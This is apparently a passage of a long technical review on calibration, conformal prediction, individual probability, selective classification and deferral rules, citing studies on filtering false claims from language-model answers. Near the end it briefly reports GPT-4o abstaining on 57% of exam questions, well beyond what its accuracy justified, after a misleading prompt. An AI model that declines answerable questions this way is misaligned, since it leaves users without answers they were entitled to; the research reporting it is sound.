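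Gibbs and colleagues tested this by predicting violent crime rates in 650 held-out communities, with a 90% coverage target. Split conformal prediction reached the target only on average over all communities. Their method also reached it when they weighted communities by the share of residents from each of four racial groups. It gave a weaker guarantee for features such as age and income, but could estimate where coverage would miss the target. It estimated coverage below 90% in older communities and above 90% in richer ones, and these estimates were accurate at the two points they checked.

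In another test, the groups were not known for new cases. The task was to identify from a microscope image which of 1,339 genetic treatments a cell had received. Conditions varied between experiments, but a new image might not come with a record of its experiment, so Gibbs and colleagues trained a program to guess the experiment from the image and used its probabilities in place of group labels. This gave good coverage across experiments and cell types, while split conformal prediction gave very uneven coverage. A hospital without records of its scanners might do something similar. But the test images came from the same 14 experiments as the held-out ones, so the result doesn't show what would happen in a new experiment.

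Guaranteeing coverage over a larger family of groups or shifts makes the prediction sets larger. In a simulation where no feature was related to the outcome, adding features still widened the sets and increased the worst coverage error. If the fit has at least as many adjustable parameters as there are cases, it can match any misfit, so the set includes every answer. An engineer therefore has to choose which groups to protect, as with multicalibration.

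### Guarantees for a new hospital

When data come from several hospitals, a patient at a new hospital isn't exchangeable with patients at the old ones. Duchi, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios*, assume instead that the hospitals themselves are exchangeable. In one of their methods, the engineer finds the cut-off that each held-out hospital would need to reach the target coverage, then picks a high value from that list. With 19 held-out hospitals and 90% confidence, this is the 18th smallest. The sets then have at least a 90% chance of reaching their target coverage among the new hospital's patients.

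The average is now over hospitals, so as many as one new hospital in ten could fall short of the target coverage. The sets can also be larger than necessary, as Duchi and colleagues found in experiments with brain-chemistry sensors and species classification. They made the sets smaller by using limited information from the new setting.

### Limiting the typical miss rate

Lee and Ren (2025), in *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control*, consider a local miss rate around each input, averaged over similar inputs, rather than a single rate for the whole population. Their main method limits the root mean square of these local rates, which gives high rates more influence than a plain average would. The guarantee holds for any population and any sample size.

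The 95/45 example shows the difference. The miss rates are 5% for nine tenths of patients and 55% for the rest, which gives a mean of 10%. If the neighbourhoods keep the two groups apart, the root mean square is

√(0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.55²) = √0.0325 ≈ 0.18.

A limit of 0.10 would therefore rule out these sets, although they satisfy the ordinary guarantee. Sets that meet this limit can miss every time for at most 1% of patients, compared with 10% under the ordinary guarantee.

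A rare group can still go completely unprotected, and so can a larger group if the neighbourhoods mix it with well-covered patients. The new target is at least as strict as the old one, because a root mean square is never smaller than the mean. Any increase in set size seems to depend on the data. Lee and Ren found that their sets were about the same size as ordinary conformal sets in easy settings, where the ordinary sets already covered different inputs about equally well.

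### Removing claims from a language model's answer

A language model can word an answer in endless ways, so listing every acceptable one isn't practical. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, make the answer less specific instead. "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" is true whether he was born at Sinking Spring Farm in Hodgenville or anywhere else in the state, so this vaguer statement works like a prediction set containing every possible birthplace in Kentucky.

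In practice, their method divides an answer into separate claims and removes those with low confidence:

1. GPT-4 splits each held-out answer into claims and gives each one a confidence score.
2. For each answer, the program finds the lowest threshold at which, there and at every higher threshold, all the remaining claims are right. An empty answer counts as right.
3. It sorts these thresholds and takes the one in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉.
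4. It removes every claim below that threshold from new answers.

If the questions are exchangeable, a filtered answer has at least a 1 − α chance of containing no errors. Filtering raised the share of fully correct GPT-4 answers from 30% to 80% on FActScore (short biographies), from 78% to 93% on NaturalQuestions and from 75% to 95% on MATH, while keeping most of the claims. But one filtered biography in five still contained a mistake. The evidence for the biographies is also thin, because only 25 were annotated, according to *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024).

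Cherian and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for biographies of 8,516 people with Wikipedia pages. After they applied Mohri and Hashimoto's filter, the answers were less reliable for people with less popular pages, so someone who mostly asks about obscure people would get less reliable answers than the guarantee suggests. The method with adjustable cut-offs kept more claims about popular people and fewer about obscure ones, which brought reliability close to the target at every level of popularity. But the target in this experiment allowed up to three false claims per biography, because the available confidence scores were only weakly related to whether a claim was true.

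The filter can also remove too much. On medical questions with a 90% target, filtering by the usual confidence score kept only 24% of claims on average. Cherian and colleagues raised this to 39% by training a weighted combination of four scores to keep as many claims as possible. When they asked how often people need a shingles vaccine, the filter had to delete nearly the whole answer to reach 90%.

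They therefore let the target vary between questions, aiming to keep at least 70% of the claims in each answer. The shingles answer kept almost all its claims, but with only a 63% guarantee that none of them were false. Across the medical questions, the stated probabilities ranged from 50% to 85% and matched how often the answers were free of errors. The method can also guarantee this match within chosen groups, such as questions about one area of medicine.

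These probabilities are very close to multicalibrated confidence scores, so the 63% for the shingles answer is only an average over similar answers in its group.

"Free of errors" also has a narrow meaning in the medical experiment. It means that GPT-3.5 judged every claim to agree with a reference answer, and language models had written many of the reference answers. Only 201 questions had answers from doctors that serve as the benchmark's gold standard. The guarantee is about agreement with these labels, so an answer can count as free of errors and still contain a false claim if a label is wrong.

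*Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (2026) applies conformal methods to the opening parts of a language model's reasoning, and *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* (2026) deals with sets of answers. If such a set contains only answers sampled from the model, its coverage has an upper limit, because it can't include a right answer that the model never produces.

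### When the system chooses its cases

So far, coverage has been an average over all the cases that arrive. A system that passes some cases to a doctor acts only on the ones it keeps, and coverage among those can be much lower. In the 95/45 example, if a rule keeps equal numbers of patients from the two groups and coverage within each group doesn't change, coverage among the kept patients is only 70%.

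Angelopoulos and colleagues give an example from drug research, in which a company follows up only the compounds that a model predicts will be highly effective. The prediction intervals may contain the true value for 90% of all compounds but for a much smaller share of the selected ones. A high prediction can come from a good compound or from an overestimate, so choosing compounds with high predictions can also select for overestimates.

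Selecting cases by the size of their sets is especially risky. It seems natural for a hospital to act on a diagnosis if the set contains only one answer and to call a doctor otherwise. Suppose there are two possible diagnoses, every set contains one or both, and the sets cover 900 of 1,000 patients. A set with both diagnoses can't miss, so all 100 misses are in the sets with one. If 400 patients have such sets, the hospital acts on 400 diagnoses and gets 100 of them wrong. Its error rate is 25%, even though the sets have 90% coverage. In general,

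error rate among kept cases = overall miss rate / share of cases kept.

The cases this rule keeps therefore always have an error rate at least as high as the overall miss rate. For a given miss rate, the fewer cases the system keeps, the higher their error rate.

Selection-aware methods correct this by calculating the cut-off only from the held-out cases that the selection rule would keep. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that coverage among selected cases is then at least the target, if all the cases are exchangeable and the rule doesn't depend on their order. The rule can be a fixed threshold on the model's prediction or pick the ten highest predictions in the whole dataset. If the rule uses the answers as well as the inputs, the program has to rerun the selection for every candidate answer, which takes more computation.

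This correction uses fewer held-out cases. If a rule keeps 5% of cases, only about 100 of 2,000 held-out cases are available to calculate the cut-off. The guarantee is still an average over the kept cases, so a hospital worried about old machines needs a separate cut-off for the kept scans from those machines, calculated from even fewer cases.

The correction can't make the 400 diagnoses reliable either. The model is right on only 75% of them, so many of their new sets would have to contain both diagnoses to reach 90% coverage. If the hospital acted only on the patients whose new sets still had one diagnosis, it would be selecting again, and the new guarantee wouldn't apply to that smaller group. A hospital that wants to act on single answers needs to limit the error rate among the cases it acts on, and a coverage guarantee alone doesn't do that.

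## Can any guarantee hold for every single input?

Coverage, like calibration, is an average over a set of cases, even when that set includes only the cases a system keeps. A patient would rather have a guarantee about their own scan. Whether that is possible depends partly on what it means for a score to be right about a single case.

### What is one person's probability?

Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, considers the risk that a man called Sam will die in the next 12 months. The usual approach is to pick a few facts about Sam, such as his age and whether he smokes, and calculate the death rate among people who share them, who are called his reference class. The reference-class problem is that picking other facts gives a different class and usually a different rate, and both rates are correct. Using every known fact doesn't solve this, because the class shrinks until it contains only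 Sam, who will either die within the year or not.

Perhaps the frequency would settle as one added more facts, and the limit would be Sam's real risk. Dawid calls this "deep" risk and sees little evidence for it. Enough detail about the thumb, the coin and the air might make even a coin toss predictable, with a probability of 0 or 1 (quantum effects aside). Dawid suspects nobody means information that deep, but admits it is unclear where to stop.

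Repeating the event doesn't always help either. Dawid imagines a student, Karl, whose confidence rises with every exam he passes and falls with every one he fails. An urn that starts with one red ball (a pass) and one green ball (a fail) can model this. After each draw, the ball goes back with another of the same colour. The share of red draws eventually settles at a value that depends on the early draws and is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The chance of red on the first draw is 1/2, so the long-run frequency doesn't give Karl's chance of passing his first exam.

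An earlier section asked whether adding more information about a case always ends in one true probability. For many questions put to an AI model, it ends in 0 or 1. If an exam question has a fixed answer and the model always gives the same reply to the same text, the reply is either right or wrong, and so Q, the true probability given the whole input, is 1 or 0. Any score in between is then too high for every wrong answer and too low for every right one. This would be true of the best forecaster imaginable, so overconfidence in this sense isn't much of a criticism. (If the model picks its words partly at random, Q can lie in between. A model that gets a question right in 70% of attempts has a Q of 0.7.)

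We can more usefully define individual overconfidence relative to information that someone could have had. A score is overconfident about a case, given some information, if it exceeds the share of right answers among all cases that look the same on that information. In the example of 800 ordinary and 200 unusual scans, the model is right on 108 of the unusual ones, or 54%, so a score of 0.9 is overconfident by 0.36 given that a scan is unusual. This holds even if it was already determined which 108 the model would get right.

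Dawid reaches a similar result by starting from the forecasts. Suppose it rains every other day and a forecaster always announces 50%. These forecasts are calibrated overall, but on the odd days alone it rains either every time or never. Dawid therefore requires calibration on every subset of days that someone could pick out using the forecaster's information. If two forecasters with the same information both meet this requirement, the difference between their forecasts must shrink towards zero as the days go by. In this sense, individual probabilities are almost unique once the information is fixed.

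The right probabilities are easy to find when a forecaster has little information. If the forecaster knows only which of nine risk categories an offender belongs to, the right probabilities are the reoffending rates in those categories. Dawid warns that with rich information, the right forecasts typically can't be computed and may not exist. Two such forecasters are also guaranteed to agree only in the limit, and they can still disagree widely on any finite set of days.

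### Making two models settle a disagreement

Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, found a version that works with limited data. Suppose a hospital has two models of the same event, and their probabilities differ by more than 0.2 for 20% of patients. If the hospital splits these patients by which model gives the higher probability, the larger group contains at least 10% of all patients, and the models' average predictions for it differ by more than 0.2. The observed frequency in that group must therefore be at least 0.1 away from one of the averages. The frequency is easy to measure in a group this large, so the data will show that at least one model is wrong, even though nobody knows the true probability for any patient.

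The hospital then shifts the refuted model's predictions in that group until their average is right. This lowers the model's Brier score by at least 0.1 × 0.1² = 0.001. If the models still disagree on 20% of patients, the hospital repeats the procedure. As with multicalibration, the Brier score limits the number of rounds, here to 2,000 for the two models together. In general, if the models differ by more than ε on a share α of cases, each round lowers the refuted model's Brier score by at least αε²/8.

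The shift is the same kind of patch, but nobody has to specify the group beforehand. Suppose one model gives 0.9 to all 1,000 answers, while another gives 0.99 to 800 of them and 0.54 to the 200 unusual cases. The models disagree most on those 200, and counting the right answers among them shows that 0.9 is wrong for that group. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) describes an extension by Du and colleagues that makes the models agree on the best action for each person as well as on the probabilities.

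Equally accurate models often disagree in practice. Roth and colleagues explain that this happens because engineers usually choose among models of one type, such as small decision trees. The patched model needn't belong to that type, so it can improve on both original models.

The procedure guarantees only that the models agree, and they can agree and still be wrong. If two models both give 0.9 to all 1,000 answers, they agree from the start, and nothing prompts anyone to look at the unusual cases. Outcomes alone also can't reveal the true probabilities. Roth and colleagues point out that no weather record could show whether every day had a 1/2 chance of rain or whether God chose the wet days before the start of time.

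They also consider a man called Kasey, one of the 1% of people on whom the models still disagree. They can say nothing about his true probability, but there are few enough people like him that an institution can send their cases to a panel of experts or give them the benefit of the doubt. This is a sensible use of disagreement, but the panel will never see a case on which both models make the same mistake.

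### Why no test can certify individual forecasts

Most of the reasoning in the story about God and the rain also applies to a formal impossibility result. In *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting*, Zhao, Ma and Ermon (2020) study forecasts of numbers, such as how far a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure. Each forecast is a probability distribution. It is individually calibrated if, for that patient, the outcome has a 50% chance of falling below the predicted median, a 10% chance of falling below the predicted 10th percentile, and so on. A deterministic forecaster, which always gives the same forecast for the same input, can achieve this for every patient only by giving each patient's true distribution.

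If exact inputs never repeat, no test on finite data can verify that a forecaster's probabilities are right for every input. The reason is that two different populations can produce data that look the same. In the first, each patient's result is random and the forecasts give the correct probabilities. In the second, one random draw from the forecast distribution fixed each patient's result in advance. Since each patient appears only once, the data look the same either way, so a test that usually passes the forecaster in the first population must also usually pass it in some version of the second. But in the second population the forecaster is wrong about every patient, because it spreads its probability over many results when only one was possible.

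A learning method guaranteed to produce individually calibrated forecasts would itself serve as such a test, so no method can offer that guarantee either.

If nothing in the input could have helped anyone predict the results in the second population, the forecaster did as well as anyone could, and whether to call it wrong is almost a philosophical question. But the same data could also come from a population where some obscure pattern in the input does predict the results, and a test can rule out only the patterns it has enough data to check.

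### Why sets with guaranteed coverage for everyone are useless

Prediction sets have the same problem. Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) proved that no useful method can guarantee coverage at every input for every possible population, and Angelopoulos and colleagues give a short proof. Suppose a method guarantees that, for any exact photograph, its set will contain the right diagnosis at least 90% of the time. For a photograph of an obviously harmless mole, the guarantee must also hold in a slightly altered population where one patient in a million has exactly this photograph and has melanoma. No other patient's photograph is identical, so in that population this photograph always means melanoma, and the method's set must include melanoma for it at least 90% of the time.

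Suppose the method learns from 1,000 cases. The chance that they include any of the added patients is at most 0.1%, so the method must behave almost the same way in the original population, where it must include melanoma for the harmless mole at least 89.9% of the time. This figure approaches 90% as the added patients become rarer. The same argument works for any photograph and any diagnosis.

With three possible diagnoses, the sets must therefore contain at least 2.7 of them on average. A program could do equally well without using the photograph, by listing all three diagnoses 90% of the time and none the rest of the time. If the outcome is a number with no upper or lower limit, the range must be infinitely long at least 90% of the time. This is true even for simple populations, because a method that must be valid for every population can't rely on the population being simple.

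Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*, derive the result from the classical theory of statistical tests. A prediction set can be seen as all the answers that some test fails to reject. The test may reject the right answer at most 10% of the time, and the sets are small if it often rejects wrong ones. They show that a test that meets this limit at every single input also rejects a randomly picked answer at most 10% of the time, the same limit that applies to the right answer.

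All these results depend on new inputs never having appeared before. With nine risk categories, a separate cut-off for each can reach the target coverage. The number of possible prompts or photographs is also finite, but nearly every new one is missing from the held-out data, so using a separate cut-off for each would nearly always mean listing every answer. Guaranteeing coverage for all groups above a certain size, instead of for every single input, barely helps (as mentioned in an earlier section).

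To get anything better, one has to change the forecasts, collect a different kind of data or assume something about the world.

### Adding randomness to the forecast

Zhao and colleagues add randomness to the forecasts. Their forecaster draws a random number r between 0 and 1 each time and learns to place the actual outcome at that percentile of its forecast. Suppose a patient's blood pressure will fall by 12 points. If r is 0.5, the ideal forecast has its median at 12. If r is 0.9, the forecast is lower, so that 12 is its 90th percentile, and if r is 0.1, it is higher. Over many draws for this patient, the outcome is below the predicted median half the time. If this works for every patient, it also works for every group, including groups nobody specified in advance. Engineers can check it with one outcome per patient, because they know r and can see whether the outcome fell near that percentile.

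The "half the time" refers to the forecaster's own random draws, but a patient hears only one forecast, which may be much too high. Averaging several draws would steady the forecast, but it voids the guarantee. Individual calibration also conflicts with the need for narrow, useful forecasts, especially when outcomes vary a lot among patients with the same input, because the forecasts must then be very wide. In a test on crime rates in different communities, training for individual calibration reduced the error in the worst groups but made the forecasts wider. The method also covers only numerical outcomes, so it doesn't directly apply to the probability that an answer is right.

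The randomness helps most against people who exploit a model's mistakes. Zhao and colleagues simulated a bank whose customers can predict when it will overrate them and apply for loans then. The randomised forecaster did much better than an ordinary one against these customers, because it had fewer consistent mistakes to exploit. It did worse than the ordinary one when customers applied at random. Most patients are more like the customers who applied at random, so a hospital would usually get worse results in exchange for protection it seldom needs.

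### Collecting two outcomes for the same input

A second independent outcome for each input reveals much of what one outcome can't. Compare two collections of coins that a model can't tell apart, so it gives heads a probability of 0.5 every time:

| Coins | Heads on one toss | Two tosses of the same coin match |
|---|---|---|
| All fair | 50% | 50% |
| Half land heads 90% of the time, half 10% | 50% | 82% |

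Tossing each coin once can't distinguish the collections, but tossing each coin twice does. More generally, if Y₁ and Y₂ are independent outcomes for the same input, both average Q, so

E[(Y₁ − S)(Y₂ − S)] = E[(Q − S)²].

The right-hand side is the calibration loss plus the grouping loss. It equals 0.4² = 0.16 in the second collection and 0.0324 in the example of 1,000 answers. Multiplying the errors of cases with neighbouring scores, as Chatterjee and Barber do, gives only the calibration loss, because those cases have similar scores but different inputs. With pairs that share an input, an analyst can set both an upper and a lower limit on the hidden error without finding the features that cause it.

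*Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) uses pairs of outcomes for the same input to train a model that estimates its own error on each input. The model predicts one outcome, is given that outcome, and then predicts the other. If it has learned that a coin is fair, the first toss doesn't change its prediction for the second. If it can't determine which way a coin is biased, a first toss of heads raises its probability of another head from 0.5 to 0.82. The product 0.5 × (0.82 − 0.5) = 0.16 is its estimate of the average squared distance between score and true probability. The title comes from an analogy with a student who copies an answer only if he doesn't already know it.

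For yes-or-no outcomes, Johnson and colleagues can correct these estimates with held-out pairs and get a guarantee that needs no assumptions about the model or the population. If the corrected estimate for an input is v, then Q is within √(v/0.05) of the score for at least 95% of inputs. That distance is 0.1 when v = 0.0005, but it grows to 0.8 when v = 0.0324, which makes the guarantee nearly useless. They also point out that the 95% is an average over inputs. For one fixed input, the range either contains Q or doesn't, and the failures could all be unusual scans.

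The estimates were good in a test on small photographs, each labelled by more than 50 people, where Q is the share of people who choose a given label. The best version estimated the average squared error, summed over the ten labels, at 0.054, and the actual figure was 0.052. A common alternative is to measure how much eight separately trained networks disagree. This gave 0.014 when the actual error was 0.053. On a harder version of the task, the networks' actual error rose to 0.148, but their disagreement stayed at 0.014. Agreement between models can therefore be very misleading, as the limits of reconciliation would suggest.

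The main obstacle is getting the second outcome. A patient survives an operation or doesn't, and nobody can repeat the operation to get another outcome. Two doctors can read the same scan, but then Q becomes the share of doctors who would see a tumour, not the probability that the patient has one. If a question has a fixed answer and the model always gives the same reply, the second outcome is a copy of the first, and the formula returns the ordinary Brier score.

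### Assuming that similar inputs behave alike

If the true probability changes only gradually from one input to the next, an analyst can estimate it for a new patient from similar patients. This assumption rules out the altered population in the melanoma argument, where one photograph had a completely different true probability from others almost identical to it.

Strong enough assumptions give an exact guarantee at every input. Tibshirani and colleagues use the example of the standard prediction interval from linear regression. If the outcome is a linear function of the inputs plus normally distributed noise with constant variance, the interval has exactly the stated coverage at every input. If the true relationship is curved, coverage can be poor at inputs where the line fits badly.

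Assuming only smoothness is safer but gives a weaker guarantee. Barber and colleagues note that methods based on it reach conditional coverage only as the data grows without limit. Zhao and colleagues add that such assumptions are hard to verify and become less useful as the number of input features grows. If we divide the range of each measurement into tenths, one measurement gives 10 cells to fill with data and ten measurements give 10 billion. The result also depends on how one measures similarity, as it did in the searches for hidden errors.

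### Answering only when every possible rule agrees

A model can be right every time it answers if enough is known about the form of the correct rule. Suppose a disease is present exactly when some blood measurement is above a threshold, but nobody knows the threshold. Among past patients, the highest healthy reading was 3.1 and the lowest in a sick patient was 4.0. The threshold must lie between these numbers, so the model can safely call anyone at or below 3.1 healthy and anyone at or above 4.0 sick. It should abstain in between.

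The general method keeps every rule in a chosen class that fits all the past cases. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (2026) calls this collection by its standard name, the version space. The program answers if all the remaining rules agree and abstains otherwise. El-Yaniv and Wiener studied this idea in 2010 as selective classification. *Fast classification rates without standard margin assumptions* (2019) summarizes the requirement as always giving the same answer as the best rule in the class, while abstaining as little as possible. Every answer the program gives is then correct if that best rule makes no errors.

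This guarantee holds for each input, even if new patients don't resemble the old ones, as long as the same rule still determines who is sick. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) uses it to deal with an opponent who inserts strange cases. The program never answers any of them wrongly, so we only need to measure how often it abstains on ordinary cases.

The program rarely abstains when the disease is present above some unknown threshold. A new patient's reading falls in the gap only if it is the highest healthy reading or the lowest sick one among all patients so far, including the new one. With 999 past patients, the chance of this is at most 2 in 1,000. But suppose the disease is present only within some unknown, possibly very narrow, range of readings. If none of the past patients was sick, that range could include any reading that hasn't come up yet,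 so the program must abstain on all of them.

These situations differ in a quantity called the star number. It is the size of the largest set of inputs where some rule in the class has, for each input, a rival that disagrees with it on that input and no other in the set. Such a rival is much like the patient added to the population in the melanoma argument. The star number is 2 for thresholds and infinite for ranges. The 2023 paper cites a theorem that the share of abstentions can be made to fall towards zero for every distribution of inputs only if the star number is finite. Neural networks large enough to fit any set of labels have the same problem as ranges, since for nearly every new scan, two such networks can fit all the past cases and give opposite answers.

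The guarantee also requires the true rule to be in the class. If the disease also occurs at very low readings, the threshold program will confidently label those patients healthy. Wrong labels in the data can also eliminate the true rule. *The Relationship Between Agnostic Selective Classification Active Learning and the Disagreement Coefficient* (2017) studies methods for classes without a perfect rule. Whenever these methods answer, they match the best rule in the class with high probability, but that rule can be wrong about a patient. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) allows for randomly wrong labels by discarding a threshold only after it has made clearly more errors than the best one. The expected number of mistakes then stays bounded as cases accumulate, but it is no longer zero.

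### Bounding harm across many theories

Bengio and colleagues handle uncertainty about the right rule differently in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024). They start with a list of theories about how the world works, each of which gives a probability that a proposed action will cause harm. Each theory is weighted by its plausibility, and Bayes' rule updates the weights as data arrive. The simplest estimate of the probability of harm is the weighted average over the theories, but this can be far too low if the true theory has a small weight.

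These bounds use the fact that evidence seldom counts heavily against the true theory. If the true theory generates the data, the chance that its weight ever falls below 5% of its starting value is at most 5%. For example, if its weight starts at 0.1, there is at least a 95% chance that it never drops below 0.005. The bound is then the largest product of any theory's current weight and the probability of harm it gives, divided by 0.005. With the same 95% probability, this bound is at least as high as the true probability of harm for every action at every time.

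This bound is extremely cautious. Suppose one theory has a weight of 0.98 and gives a 0.01% chance of harm, and the other has a weight of 0.02 and gives a 20% chance. The weighted average is about 0.4%, but the bound is 0.02 × 0.2 / 0.005 = 80%. A related bound takes the highest probability of harm among the theories that have enough weight that they might still be true. Here it gives 20%, and it would drop to 0.01% once more data had pushed the second theory's weight below 0.005.

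Unlike a calibration guarantee, these bounds don't let a low risk for one patient offset a high risk for another. The 95% is a probability over the data the system sees, and in the other 5% of cases many of its bounds could fail together. The bounds also require the true theory to be on the list, and someone has to assume a starting weight for it without knowing which theory it is. A smaller weight is safer but makes the bounds looser. If none of a hospital's theories included the age of its machines, every patient could get a low bound on risk, including those scanned on the old machines.

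## When is a calibrated score enough to decide whether to defer?

Without strong assumptions, a hospital can't get a useful guarantee for every patient. It still has to decide which cases the model handles alone and which go to a doctor, often relying mainly on a confidence score. A calibrated score can be good enough for this, but it can fail badly if the most harmful mistakes occur where the score is too high.

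### Comparing two costs

Let L be the cost of acting on a wrong answer and d the cost of deferral, meaning the doctor's time and the delay. Assume for now that the doctor is always right. If the model's answer is right with probability p, acting on it has an expected cost of (1 − p)L, so deferral is cheaper when

(1 − p)L > d.

This is the same as deferring whenever p is below 1 − d/L. With an error cost of 14 and a deferral cost of 2, the cut-off is about 0.86. Statisticians call this Chow's rule, and *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) credits it to a 1970 paper by Chow. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses different units, with one point for a right answer and a penalty for a wrong one, as in the earlier example of users with different costs. Answering then requires a 91% chance of being right if the penalty is 10,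 and a 99% chance if it is 100.

The p in Chow's rule is the true probability, but the hospital only has the score S. If the score is calibrated and every error causes the same loss L, a share 1 − S of the answers with score S are wrong, so the average loss from acting on one of them is (1 − S)L. Before using any rule that depends only on the score, the hospital can therefore correctly predict the rule's average loss by adding up these losses over all the scores. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) note in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* that Chow's rule with S in place of p is also the best of those rules.

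In the earlier example, the model gives a score of 0.9 to all 800 ordinary answers, of which 99% are right, and all 200 unusual ones, of which 54% are right. With L = 14 and d = 2, acting on an answer has an expected loss of 0.1 × 14 = 1.4, which is less than the loss of 2 from deferring, so the hospital acts on every answer. It expects to lose 1,400 in total, and it does, because 100 answers are wrong and each error loses 14. If the model had given every answer the uncalibrated score of 0.97, the hospital would still have lost 1,400 but would have expected to lose only 420.

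The prediction is right, but the loss is much higher than necessary. If the hospital could recognise the unusual cases and defer them, its loss would be 400 from deferrals plus 8 × 14 = 112 from errors in the ordinary cases, a total of 512.

### When the costly errors are the hidden ones

Now suppose an error costs 5 in an ordinary case and 50 in an unusual one. The average stake is still 14, so a hospital that uses this average acts on everything and again expects to lose 1,400:

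| Cost of an error | Expected loss, acting on all | Actual loss, acting on all | Loss if only unusual cases are deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 in every case | 1,400 | 1,400 | 512 |
| 5 if ordinary, 50 if unusual | 1,400 | 4,640 | 440 |

The actual loss is 8 × 5 + 92 × 50 = 4,640, more than three times the prediction and more than ten times the loss from deferring the unusual cases. The scores are still perfectly calibrated. The prediction fails because errors are more common where they cost more. Among cases with the same score, the average loss from acting is

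average stake × (1 − S) + covariance of stake and error.

Here that is 1.40 + 3.24 = 4.64 per case. Calibration settles the first term but doesn't limit the second.

Using each case's own stake improves Chow's rule. The expected loss from acting is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 in an ordinary case and 0.1 × 50 = 5 in an unusual one. If deferring carries a loss of 2, the rule defers all 200 unusual cases, which is the right decision even though the score is far too high for them.

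But if the loss from deferring a case is 6, the same rule acts on the unusual cases, because the expected loss from acting, calculated from the score, is only 5. The actual average loss is 0.46 × 50 = 23 per unusual case. The total loss is again 4,640, compared with 1,240 if the unusual cases were deferred. Knowing the stakes therefore helps only when the error in the score is too small to change the decision. If the scores were calibrated separately at each level of stake (a simple case of the group guarantees described earlier), the hospital could again predict the loss of any rule that uses the score and the stake.

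### Thresholds can widen the gap between groups

Hospitals seldom know these costs exactly, so engineers usually describe a deferral rule with two other numbers. The answer rate is the share of cases that are not deferred, and the selective risk is the error rate among those cases. In the example, acting on every prediction gives an answer rate of 100% and a selective risk of 10%. Deferring the unusual cases lowers these to 80% and 1%.

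Selective risk is also an average, so it can hide a high error rate in a small group of cases. If a rule kept the 800 ordinary cases and 20 unusual ones, its selective risk would be about 2%, although the model would be wrong on 46% of the unusual cases the rule kept.

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues showed in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) that real thresholds can have this effect. On five datasets of photographs, text and chest X-rays, they raised the confidence threshold step by step and measured each group's accuracy on the cases the model still answered. Average accuracy rose on all five. In the group where the model was least accurate to begin with, accuracy rose slowly on one dataset, went up and down on three, and fell on the last. The dataset where it rose contained pairs of sentences, and answering half as many cases raised accuracy there from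 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst.

The X-ray models had to detect fluid around the lung. Doctors often treat this with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube instead of the fluid. It may then be confident that patients with fluid but no tube are healthy, even though they may simply not have been diagnosed yet. A rule that defers only the least confident cases won't defer these errors.

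Jones and colleagues explain the pattern by counting the model's confidence as positive when it is right and negative when it is wrong. If these numbers follow a bell curve centred above zero in some group, raising the threshold removes errors faster than right answers, and accuracy among the kept cases rises. If the curve is centred below zero, because most answers in the group are wrong, accuracy falls. Thresholds therefore tend to widen existing differences in accuracy between groups. Deferral helped every group after a training method made accuracy similar across them, but that method needed group labels during training. Earlier work had found models using misleading shortcuts on all five datasets, so the results don't show how common the problem is.

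### Recalibration doesn't increase the share a model can keep

Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, measured how useful confidence is for deferral in 16 African languages. In the main test, seven open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters answered 500 exam questions, professionally translated from English into each language. Grimbly used each model's error rate on all the English questions as a limit. On average, a model could answer 7.6% of the questions in an African language, starting with those it was most confident about, without exceeding that limit.

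Recalibrating each model separately in each language with Platt scaling reduced the ECE from 0.43 to about 0.05, but the share barely changed because the answers stayed in the same order. A model can therefore be well calibrated within every group and still be of little use for deferral. Recalibration is still worth doing, because a fixed cut-off on the original inflated scores would probably have let through many wrong answers.

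With a perfect ranking of the same answers, the models could have kept 50.8% of the questions. A perfect ranking puts all the right answers first and then adds wrong ones until the error rate reaches the limit, so the share kept equals the accuracy in the African language divided by the accuracy in English. That share is about half because the models were about half as accurate in the African languages. Poor ranking accounts for the drop from 50.8% to 7.6%. The AUROC was 0.60 in the African languages and 0.82 in English.

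It is unclear whether the models' confidence is worse in these languages or the questions are harder for them. When Grimbly kept only the hardest English questions, so that accuracy matched, the difference in AUROC nearly disappeared. When questions were matched by their difficulty in English, most of the difference in AUROC remained, but so did most of the difference in accuracy. The 7.6% also comes from using the same answers to choose the cut-off and measure the errors, whereas a clinic would have to choose its cut-off in advance.

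### Do language models act on their own confidence?

A developer could let the language model decide whether to abstain by stating in the prompt how much harm a wrong answer or an abstention would do. This works only if the model's decision depends on both its confidence and the stated harms.

There is good evidence that a language model's confidence affects whether it abstains from answering. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 1,000 multiple-choice questions, first without and then with an option to abstain. Its confidence in the first round predicted its abstentions in the second much better than question difficulty did. They also changed the internal numbers of Gemma 3 27B along a direction that separates confident answers from unconfident ones. The model abstained 66.5% of the time when pushed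 towards low confidence and 7.0% of the time when pushed towards high confidence.

GPT-4o followed stated thresholds only loosely. It abstained more often as the threshold rose, but when it was 80% confident in an answer, it was already as likely to abstain as to answer at a threshold of about 46%. Gemma largely ignored the instruction until Kumaran and colleagues reworded it. When GPT-4o was free to abstain, it did so on 57% of the questions, but its accuracy on the rest was only 69%, compared with 64% on the whole set. The prompt had falsely warned that some questions might have no right option.

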